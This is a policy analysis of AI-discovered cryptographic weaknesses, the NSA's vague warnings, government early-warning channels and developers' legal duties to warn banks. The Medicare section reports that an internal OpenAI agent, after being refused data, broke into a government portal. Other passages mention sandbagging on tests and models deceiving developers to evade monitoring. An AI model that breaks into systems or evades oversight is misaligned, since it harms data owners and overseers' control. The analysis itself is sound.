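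Matishak and Martin report that in the accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for these systems, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not claim that these methods were broken. For systems that cannot switch yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

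On the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the call for a faster move. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, went further in a social media post, confirming that the company "were briefed on something", calling it "a big deal" and advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. A cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

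On December 3, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. They still thought businesses should adopt the new methods quickly.

NIST (2026) responded late that afternoon that it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up the transition "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems, and promised an earlier schedule for retiring older methods. The reassurance seems to refer to the lattice papers. NIST therefore told people that the replacement was sound, but not which of their existing methods had become weaker.

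### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, and what they withheld

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the findings in a joint statement on Saturday, December 5, writing that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public.

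Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They will now finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop those models from helping develop new attacks on common cryptography.

They did not name the affected algorithms or describe their methods, and they declined to give exact discovery dates. Their statement also leaves out how much faster the attacks are than earlier ones.

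| Finding | Who relied on the method | Told before the public | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | Nobody yet | HAWK's designers, US government, industry partners | The full attack, with code |
| Seven-round AES, July | Nobody, since AES-128 uses ten rounds | US government, industry partners | The full attack |
| 1024-bit RSA, November | Owners of old systems | No early notice on record | The method, key length and type of weakness |
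| Lattice problems, November | Users of the new post-quantum standards | US government, independent cryptographers | The full attack, with an outside assessment |
| Withheld findings, December | Unknown, but possibly most of the internet | US government, Cloudflare, possibly others | That weaknesses exist, and what they do not affect |

The migration date may be the most informative part of the statement. The two companies know exactly how serious the findings are, and they chose to move up an expensive project by years. Their target, the first half of 2027, ends less than seven months after the announcement, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The companies didn't explain how they chose the date, and an AI company that writes most of its own software can move much faster than a bank with forty-year-old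 systems. Still, anyone planning around the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031 now knows that the companies that made the findings aren't willing to wait that long.

### Who learned of the weaknesses, and when

The US government learned of the weaknesses before the public did. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported them promptly but don't give a date. On July 28, Anthropic described the HAWK and AES attacks as its strongest so far, which suggests it had not yet found these weaknesses. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic paused its cryptography research in October at the NSA's request. If the discovery prompted that request, Anthropic found the weaknesses between late July and October, and officials knew at least a month before the public did, but the pause could have had another cause.

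Cloudflare had been briefed on the problem by December 2. It handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, so briefing it early protects many people. The other companies that endorsed the government's call may also have been briefed, but only Cloudflare's chief executive is known to have confirmed it.

Britain is the only allied government that has confirmed being told. The NSA briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is valid", though he saw no immediate threat. His confirmation matters because it came from outside both the US government and the companies. The newspaper published its story on December 3, but the date of the briefing is not public. Governments without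 close ties to the NSA probably learned of the discovery from the news.

No bank is publicly known to have had early notice, and none was among the eight companies that spoke on December 2. In April, by contrast, the largest US banks got an official warning on the day Mythos Preview launched. The agencies wrote that they were greatly increasing contact with finance, energy and health care companies, so they may have held private briefings. By December 7, no financial regulator appeared to have issued its own guidance.

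### How markets reacted

Cryptocurrency owners had particular reason to worry. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and a thief who could compute private keys from public ones could spend other people's coins. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment and replace its software, but Bitcoin's users would have to agree on a new signature method.

Bitcoin fell about 20% between December 2 and December 7, from $59,296 to $47,633, according to prices displayed on Basis Desk's website. The December 7 price appears on Basis Desk's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Cryptography* (2026). Ether, the second-largest coin, fell about 11%.

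The notices probably contributed to the fall in prices, but other news must have contributed too, so the notices' effect can't be measured from prices alone. Basis Desk's index of market mood was already at "extreme fear" on December 2. Ether fell only half as far as Bitcoin, though it relies on the same kind of curve, while Toncoin, a smaller coin, lost more than half its value.

### Why the companies told the government first

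Nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics of elliptic curves, so a warning is most useful when it reaches those who can make people switch to other cryptography. In the US, NIST sets the civilian standards and the NSA decides which cryptography protects classified systems. If they set an earlier deadline for switching, vendors that sell to the government have to meet it. Neither AI company has that influence, as OpenAI found when it advised banks to stop using voice checks.

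Officials could also help check the work. Anthropic's staff had needed a month to verify an attack on a shortened cipher, and the NSA employs many mathematicians. Government contacts can reach large operators quietly, although the Guardian published its story before any official notice. As with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, outsiders sensed what was happening before the planned announcement.

The case for withholding the attack methods is even stronger. If Anthropic and OpenAI published a practical attack on common public-key algorithms, it could expose years of recorded traffic, and no later update would make those messages secret again. New systems would also stay vulnerable until those algorithms were replaced.

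However, keeping the method secret delays others only for a limited time. The two companies found weaknesses independently, which is good evidence that a third could too, and they acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Every rival also knows from their announcement that there is something to find. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, so even a fairly small group with access to a comparable model could afford to look.

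### The complaint about vague notice

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, gives the fullest criticism of how the government handled the announcement. He argues that officials alarmed people without giving them enough information to act on, and so left experts and social media to fill the gap.

Experts publicly disagreed about what the warnings meant. Prince told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken, but he added that cryptographers use "broken"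 differently from other people. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought readers were making too much of the notices and called the move a strategic priority rather than an emergency. No official source has confirmed any of these interpretations.

The differences affect what an operator with a limited budget should replace first. Suppose a bank uses P-256 on its website and 3,072-bit RSA in its card systems. If Valsorda is right, the bank should start with the website, and the card systems can wait. If Prince's assumption is right, the card systems may be just as urgent, and the NSA's suggested stopgap may not help much.

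A bank can still begin preparing without knowing which method is weak. It has to list its uses of cryptography in any case, and for many organizations that alone will take months. It can also give priority to data that must stay secret for a long time and to devices that are hard to update. So the notice's vagueness did less harm in the first weeks than it will once banks finish their lists and must decide what to replace first.

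Soghoian also worries about haste, because a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can knock important systems offline. He compares the situation with the repairs for the year 2000 date problem, which engineers had years to plan and test. An operator who knew that the attack was still impractical could test each change properly instead of cutting corners for fear that it already works.

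Not naming the algorithms is harder to justify than not describing the attack. Only two families of methods protect most of the internet, so a competent attacker has few candidates to try, and Valsorda's inference shows that the list of methods to remove may already have revealed which algorithms are affected. Foreign intelligence agencies can interpret that list at least as well as he can, and ordinary operators are the most likely to remain confused. The companies' caution is still understandable, because naming a curve would confirm the guess and might cause a rush to abandon anything that depends on it, including Bitcoin. As a compromise, they could publish a ranking of which methods to replace first, without explaining it. They could also prove that they hold a result without revealing it.

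Another objection is to telling the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems and could use a secret weakness in common encryption for spying. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use, and he considers that process unbalanced. He wants NIST to speak for the government on this subject and independent cryptographers to get briefings they are free to discuss. By his account, those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access if they talk.

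The review group might have filled that role, because its stated purposes include advising on disclosure. By December 7 it had apparently published nothing about the withheld findings. Its only known assessment covers the lattice papers, which Anthropic chose to share with the group's members.

### The NSA asks for a first look

On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much tighter control over this kind of research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the account to two people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal, the proposals would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, limit customers' use of commercial models to look for weaknesses in encryption, and let the NSA see any significant finding first. Google had largely stopped its cryptography research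 in November, and OpenAI had also paused.

Critics mainly argue that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", as the headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) puts it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think controls on research would damage national security. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point the day before the Reuters report, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

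A pause prevents leaks of findings that would otherwise have been made, but it also stops American companies from learning what else is weak, while laboratories elsewhere can carry on. In its November statement, the review group had instead asked AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. A bank could use such results to decide which methods it could safely leave until last. Under the reported proposals, the NSA would see any significant weakness first, and a bank might not hear of it until the agency agreed.

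## A government channel for early warning: the 2024 proposal and the 2026 executive order

A developer can report a dangerous capability once, to government officials who know which agencies, banks and utilities depend on the weakened defense and can warn them before the public finds out. Researchers designed such a system for the US in June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created parts of this system, but the order covers only hacking, and developers don't have to participate.

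### How the 2024 proposal would work

The researchers called their process coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They defined a dual-use capability as one that poses a serious risk to security, the economy or public safety, though defenders may be able to use it too. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, helping a novice make a biological weapon, and deceiving people on a large scale.

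Whoever discovers the capability would report it. This would usually be the developer, but could also be an outside testing firm, an independent researcher, a government tester or a worried employee. The researchers wanted Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to report within a set time. As a precedent, they cited a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report cyber incidents.

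The least finished part of the design is what should trigger a report. Many of the experts complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague, so the researchers asked NIST to develop a shared standard with developers and others. They suggested adapting a method that the cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software flaws. Analysts judge a few features of each flaw, such as how easily an attacker could automate its use and how much it could harm the public, and use those judgments to decide whether to track the flaw, attend to it or act on it.

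A report would identify the model and its developer, give the results of all relevant tests, and describe what the developer is doing about the danger. It would also state how much computing power training took, so that officials can work out who else could build a similar model. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because thieves could use them to build a competing system.

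Reports go to a coordinator, a small government office that checks them and decides who should act. The researchers estimated that a staff of 15 with a budget of $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They considered several places to put the office, including CISA and the Commerce Department, but did not choose one.

The coordinator forwards each serious report to a standing working group for that type of danger. The health department would lead the group on biological weapons, for example, and CISA would lead the one on hacking. The group tries to confirm the finding, assesses the possible damage and organizes a response with private companies. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the matter goes to the president and the National Security Council.

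The researchers illustrated this with a hypothetical hacking case. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, the developer tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find flaws so that companies can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves very little with it. That outcome depends on a year being long enough for the repairs. Seven months into Project Glasswing, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

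### A bank identity check as a test case

The design works less well for a defense that nobody can patch. Suppose a developer is testing a video model in March and plans to release it in June. Its testers find that the model can turn a single photograph into a selfie video that looks live. Of 100 such videos, 70 pass the remote identity checks that a few vendors sell to hundreds of banks.

The developer must decide whether to report this. Fraud against one bank would not threaten the national economy, but a weakness that hundreds of banks share might. Without an agreed threshold, the developer could justify reporting it or not. Suppose it reports the finding within 72 hours and attaches its test results.

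The coordinator then has to choose a working group and could easily send the report to the wrong one. In the researchers' tentative plan, CISA leads a group on deception that also includes the Federal Election Commission, an FBI task force on foreign influence and the government's consumer protection bureau. Those members suit election propaganda, but the group has no bank regulator and no one from the Treasury. The Treasury's cybersecurity office belongs to the hacking group, which might never see the report because nobody is breaking into a computer.

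If someone brings in the Treasury, the remaining steps are fairly simple. Officials repeat the test and ask bank regulators which vendors supply the checks. The developer then sends those vendors sample videos in confidence. By April the vendors know which of their products fail, and the banks that use them can start asking customers for something a video cannot supply, such as the signed data on a passport's chip. In June the developer releases the model, or waits if too few banks have switched.

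The researchers did not say when the coordinator should tell everyone else. They wanted defenders to have as much time as possible before the capability became public. A software embargo ends on a fixed date partly because vendors with unlimited time often did nothing, and banks could do the same.

### What the order of June 2026 provides

When the researchers wrote, an executive order by President Biden already required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. The researchers considered the order's legal basis shaky and wanted Congress to replace it with a law. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Congress had replaced it.

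Trump's own order, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials select "trusted partners" who will also get early access. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

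The order places the 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security* instead describes them as the 30 days before public release. Under the order's text, the government gets access first, then the partners, then the public. The order sets no minimum time between partner access and public release, the only stage that gives a bank or software vendor time to use the model before the public can.

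An earlier draft of the order would have asked for 90 days of early access. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies feared delays to their products, and that people attributed the opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents the change as a concession to business. The change may be smaller than the two numbers suggest, because The Washington Times describes the draft's 90 days as ending at the public launch. If the government had a model for 30 days and trusted partners then had it for 60, officials would still see it 90 days before the public.

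Section 2, which covers repairs, directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep companies from duplicating one another's searches for flaws, confirm the flaws they find, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches. Another clause directs CISA to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had largely left these defenders out.

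Section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that ignores the framework does not break any rule. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a bank that receives no warning cannot sue under it.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Must report, if Congress passes a law | None |
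| Dangers covered | Hacking, weapons, deception, loss of control of AI | Hacking |
| Who sets the threshold | NIST, with industry and researchers | The NSA's director, using a classified test |
| What the government gets | A written report | Use of the model |
| Who hears next | Working groups of agencies and companies | Trusted partners and clearinghouse participants |

The hypothetical video model would not fit either part of this system. The classified test covers hacking, so it would probably not detect the model's ability to forge selfies. The clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities and patches, but the weakness here is the assumption that a convincing video shows a real person. The developer could still call the Treasury, as it could before the order.

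### What the agencies have built

The clearinghouse was due on July 2 and the framework on August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The agencies delivered the clearinghouse less than two weeks late and the framework on time.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* amid growing concerns about threats, and in mid-October. No public version seems to have appeared since.

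There also seems to be no public list of models that have gone through the framework. GPT-6 Astra is the most likely case. The government reviewed it in the weeks before its September release, and that timing fits the executive order, but nobody appears to have confirmed that the review used the framework.

The White House has since added other arrangements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary September agreement on companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures concern how a developer manages itself, and a bank would get no warning from them. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported in October that CISA had no visible role in the government's newest AI security project. CISA already works with many of the companies and public bodies that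 a warning would have to reach.

More is public about the clearinghouse, which the White House announced on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating inside the Treasury. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them.

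A month later, CISA and the Treasury launched a Gold Eagle tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* says the program is believed to rely on VINCE, a reporting system that the government developed with Carnegie Mellon University. If so, Gold Eagle builds on the work of the university group that coordinated the DNS repair in 2008.

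Such a tool could help with the checking that slowed Anthropic's program. But Gold Eagle faces far more work than the office the researchers proposed. They planned for at most 1,000 reports a year, each about a capability. Gold Eagle handles individual flaws, and Anthropic's ledger alone lists tens of thousands of possible ones.

It is hard to judge whether Gold Eagle works because there seem to be no public figures on how many reports it has received or how many repairs have followed. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Before the launch, a commentary in CyberScoop warned that the clearinghouse might collect information and hold meetings but stall on the hard part. Luta Security's *Gold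 Eagle* argues that the government and most private organizations still lack basic procedures for handling flaws.

Gold Eagle also depends on companies' willingness to contribute. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said participation could be one of its biggest challenges. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by submitting their vulnerabilities. The 2024 researchers had expected this problem and wanted legal protection for anyone who reported.

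A list of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that the heads of the main bank regulators had to defend their security practices to Congress in December after attackers breached a Treasury system. Nothing public connects that breach with Gold Eagle, but companies will probably consider it when deciding whether to send reports to the Treasury.

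### Secrecy and the advantage of large companies

Large developers can deal with a classified test more easily than small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can hire people with security clearances and talk to officials regularly, while a start-up may not know whether its model is close to the threshold until it asks. Large companies are also the obvious choice for trusted partners, and a developer that helps choose the partners may favor its customers over its competitors. A partner can secure its own products, or sell protection to others, while its rivals wait.

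There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train a model to score low if they knew the questions, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. The burden on small developers is also limited while participation is voluntary.

These arguments don't apply to the rest of the framework. The White House could publish who qualifies as a partner, how long partners have early access and what they must do in return without revealing any test questions. It could also list the reviewed models after their release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept the outputs of advanced AI entirely on faith in institutions. A community bank currently cannot find out whether it qualifies for early access or whom to ask.

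### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

Companies may find it hard to refuse a review that is formally voluntary. The government is a large customer, and a developer that skipped the review would look reckless if its model later caused damage. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

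The White House rejects this reading. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, it denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The order's text only partly supports the denial, because the disclaimer applies only to what Section 3 authorizes and leaves the government's other powers unchanged. Ten days after Trump signed the order, a separate US order led Anthropic to take two models off the market.

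Other critics think the framework is too weak. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley said he would make reviews mandatory. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called voluntary reviews insufficient for models such as Claude Mythos. A developer with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer, so the reviews may mostly cover companies that would have briefed officials anyway. Anthropic, for example, briefed officials before launching Mythos, when there was no framework.

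### Whether the government will keep flaws for itself

The NSA sets the threshold, takes part in the clearinghouse and helped design the framework that gives the government early use of the models. It could also use an unreported flaw for spying, as Soghoian feared it might with the cryptography findings. The order does not require an agency to tell the vendor about a flaw it finds using models it has early access to, and the NSA is the secretariat for the government's process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws.

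A developer can partly protect itself. The order makes the government's access subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, so a developer could insist that officials report every flaw they find using its model. The framework may already include such a rule, but outsiders can't check. The developer also has the model for longer than the government does, and can use it to find flaws and report them itself.

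AI also makes hoarding flaws less attractive. If an American model finds a flaw in an afternoon, an open-weight model may find it within months, and an agency that has kept the flaw secret leaves its own country's hospitals exposed. This argument is strongest for flaws in common software. It is weaker for flaws in equipment that only a foreign army uses, but few American banks need to be warned about those.

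### Whether 30 days is enough

Thirty days is much less than the roughly 110 days the Glasswing partners typically needed to fix a reported flaw. If agencies spent the whole month testing and then told nobody, defenders would gain nothing from it.

A longer period of government access could make things worse, however, because the order gives the government access before the partners. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, and many partners were using it in March. If officials had first had sole access for 30 days, partners would have started on March 26. If that period had lasted 90 days, partners would have started on May 25, almost seven weeks after the public announcement.

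The government and its partners could instead use the model at the same time. The order allows this, since 30 days is a maximum and a developer can agree to less. Officials could also send written warnings right after the first tests. A month is long enough for a bank to stop relying on a single identity check for large transfers.

### The June ban on foreign users

The order that interrupted Anthropic's business barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for almost three weeks. It may have done this instead of blocking only some users because a ban based on nationality is difficult to apply. An AI company usually knows which business pays for an account but not each user's nationality, and an American bank may employ a British engineer.

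The ban came ten days after Anthropic announced that it was opening Project Glasswing to organizations abroad. It is unclear whether any of them lost access to Mythos Preview, the older model that the project used. But the ban showed that the US government can suddenly cut off foreign banks' and utilities' early access to such models.

Allies should therefore get written warnings as well as access to models. A written notice that a defense has failed remains useful after an ally loses that access. It can also contain less information that an attacker could use, which makes it easier for a cautious government to approve. Foreign software maintainers are a harder case because they need full technical details to fix a flaw. US export controls on hacking tools already make an exception for information shared to disclose vulnerabilities, and a future ban on foreign users could include a similar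 one.

Allied governments also need time with the models themselves. The Washington Times reports that the industry objected to the 90-day draft partly because it might keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Such tests can help the US too, because a second team may notice a danger the first one missed.

The 2024 researchers suggested that the US could pass relevant reports to close intelligence partners such as the UK and Canada, but they left the rules for sharing across borders to further research. Trump's order does not mention allies.

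### Channels in other countries

Britain has most of the parts of a channel, but they don't form a single system. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes many of its results. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on the design of those tests and warns organizations. Financial authorities can then address banks directly, as three authorities did jointly in May.

Britain's arrangement is more open than the American one, but so far it has not been faster. The May warning came weeks after the Mythos announcement, and the institute published its hardest test of GPT-6 Astra almost three months after the model's release. Britain also depends on what American companies and agencies choose to share. In December, the NSA told Britain's cyber centre about the withheld cryptography findings.

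The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission. There seems to be no public case of the Commission using such information to warn banks or utilities before a release. Canada's central bank quickly convened the country's major banks after the Mythos launch, but apparently had no earlier notice to pass on.

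Since 2021, China has required companies that sell software and network equipment there to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use some of these reports for hacking. An American developer that privately reports a flaw to a Chinese router maker can therefore expect the Chinese government to know about it within days, probably long before a patch exists.

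## What the law requires of developers and of those they warn

No US or European law appears to require an AI developer to warn banks, utilities or other defenders before it releases a model that defeats their safeguards. The federal early-access framework is voluntary. California, New York and the European Union do require reports from some developers, but those reports go to officials or the general public, and most of the firm deadlines apply only after something has gone wrong. A bank could sue a developer that failed to warn it, but would probably lose. The bank may face more legal pressure than the developer, because a bank that ignores a warning will find it harder to defend its conduct after a theft.

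### What developers must report, and when

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks by the day it releases a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

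The published summary gives defenders no advance warning if it appears on release day. The internal-use summaries may reach the state months before a release, but the office has no duty to pass them on to the people who rely on a threatened defense.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the failures that would worry a bank. To count, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, or committing a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice to a bank is directing the theft, and would rarely steal anything near $1 billion. Many voice models are probably also too small for the law to cover.

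A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Officials there could easily find out which banks use a voice check, but the act does not require them to warn those banks.

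Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission may receive this notice well before release, but learns from it only that a powerful model exists. Developers of such models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

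A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the EU's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks, including its usefulness for cyberattacks, by the time the model goes on the European market.

| Law | Before or at release | After an incident | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Risk summary by release day; internal-use summaries about every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The public; Office of Emergency Services |
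| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Risk summary by release day | 72 hours | The public; New York state officials |
| EU AI Act and its code | Notice of a systemic-risk model; risk report by market launch | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | European Commission; national authorities for some incidents |

### The Medicare breach

An incident report is sent to a known victim or an official after something has happened, whereas advance notice is a warning to possible victims about what a model could do to them. A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how different the two can be.

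Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

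OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by August 12, while reviewing past training and testing runs. They emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10. That was 83 days after the breach and about 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

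The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for taking "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). OpenAI apologized for both the intrusion and its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

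A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Counting from August 12, New York's 72 hours would have ended on August 15 and California's 15 days on August 27. Probably neither law would have covered this breach, since it hurt nobody and New York's law was not yet in force. A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the first 54 days. To discover the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely.

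If OpenAI had known before June that its test agents sometimes attacked websites during ordinary research, it could have warned governments in advance. The warning would not have named the Medicare portal, but agencies could have checked the systems they expose to the internet. OpenAI would have had to give the warning before it ran the agents, because the breach happened during internal work. A rule that requires notice only before public release would not have covered that work.

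Australia's response mostly concerns reports made after an incident. The government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes plans for a regulator, risk assessments, outside testing of models and incident reports. Outside testers could discover before a model's release that a defense would fail against it, but defenders would benefit only if the regulator told them. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

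### Whether a robbed bank could sue for negligence

If developers have no specific duty to warn, a bank would have to rely on general negligence law. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new voice model can usually fool the voice checks that many banks use. The developer tells nobody and releases the model in June. In September a thief clones the voices of 40 customers and steals $2 million. The bank refunds the customers and sues the developer. It has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused it harm.

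Duty means the law required the developer to take care to protect the bank. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes reasonable care to avoid injuring other people or damaging their property. A developer that releases a model creates a new risk, so this general duty is a natural starting point. The bank would find it much harder to sue a developer that only noticed that a competitor's model could fool the check, because the law seldom requires people to warn strangers about dangers they did not create.

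Breach means that the developer did not take reasonable care. A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 compares the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, and the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a warning to the companies that sell voice checks would have cost the developer $50,000 and reduced the chance of a $2 million theft by ten percentage points. The expected saving is $200,000, so the developer should have sent the warning. Courts also look at what other companies do. OpenAI's 2024 post shows that a developer can warn banks, but one post is not an industry custom. The developer would also argue that banks already knew voice checks were weak, and a court could reduce the bank's compensation if the bank was careless.

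Causation is harder to prove. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a victim of online theft may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. The bank must also show that it would probably have acted on a warning. If the jury sees only a 40% chance that the bank would have switched off its voice check by September, the bank loses. The developer's lawyers could point to banks that adopted voice checks after OpenAI advised against them.

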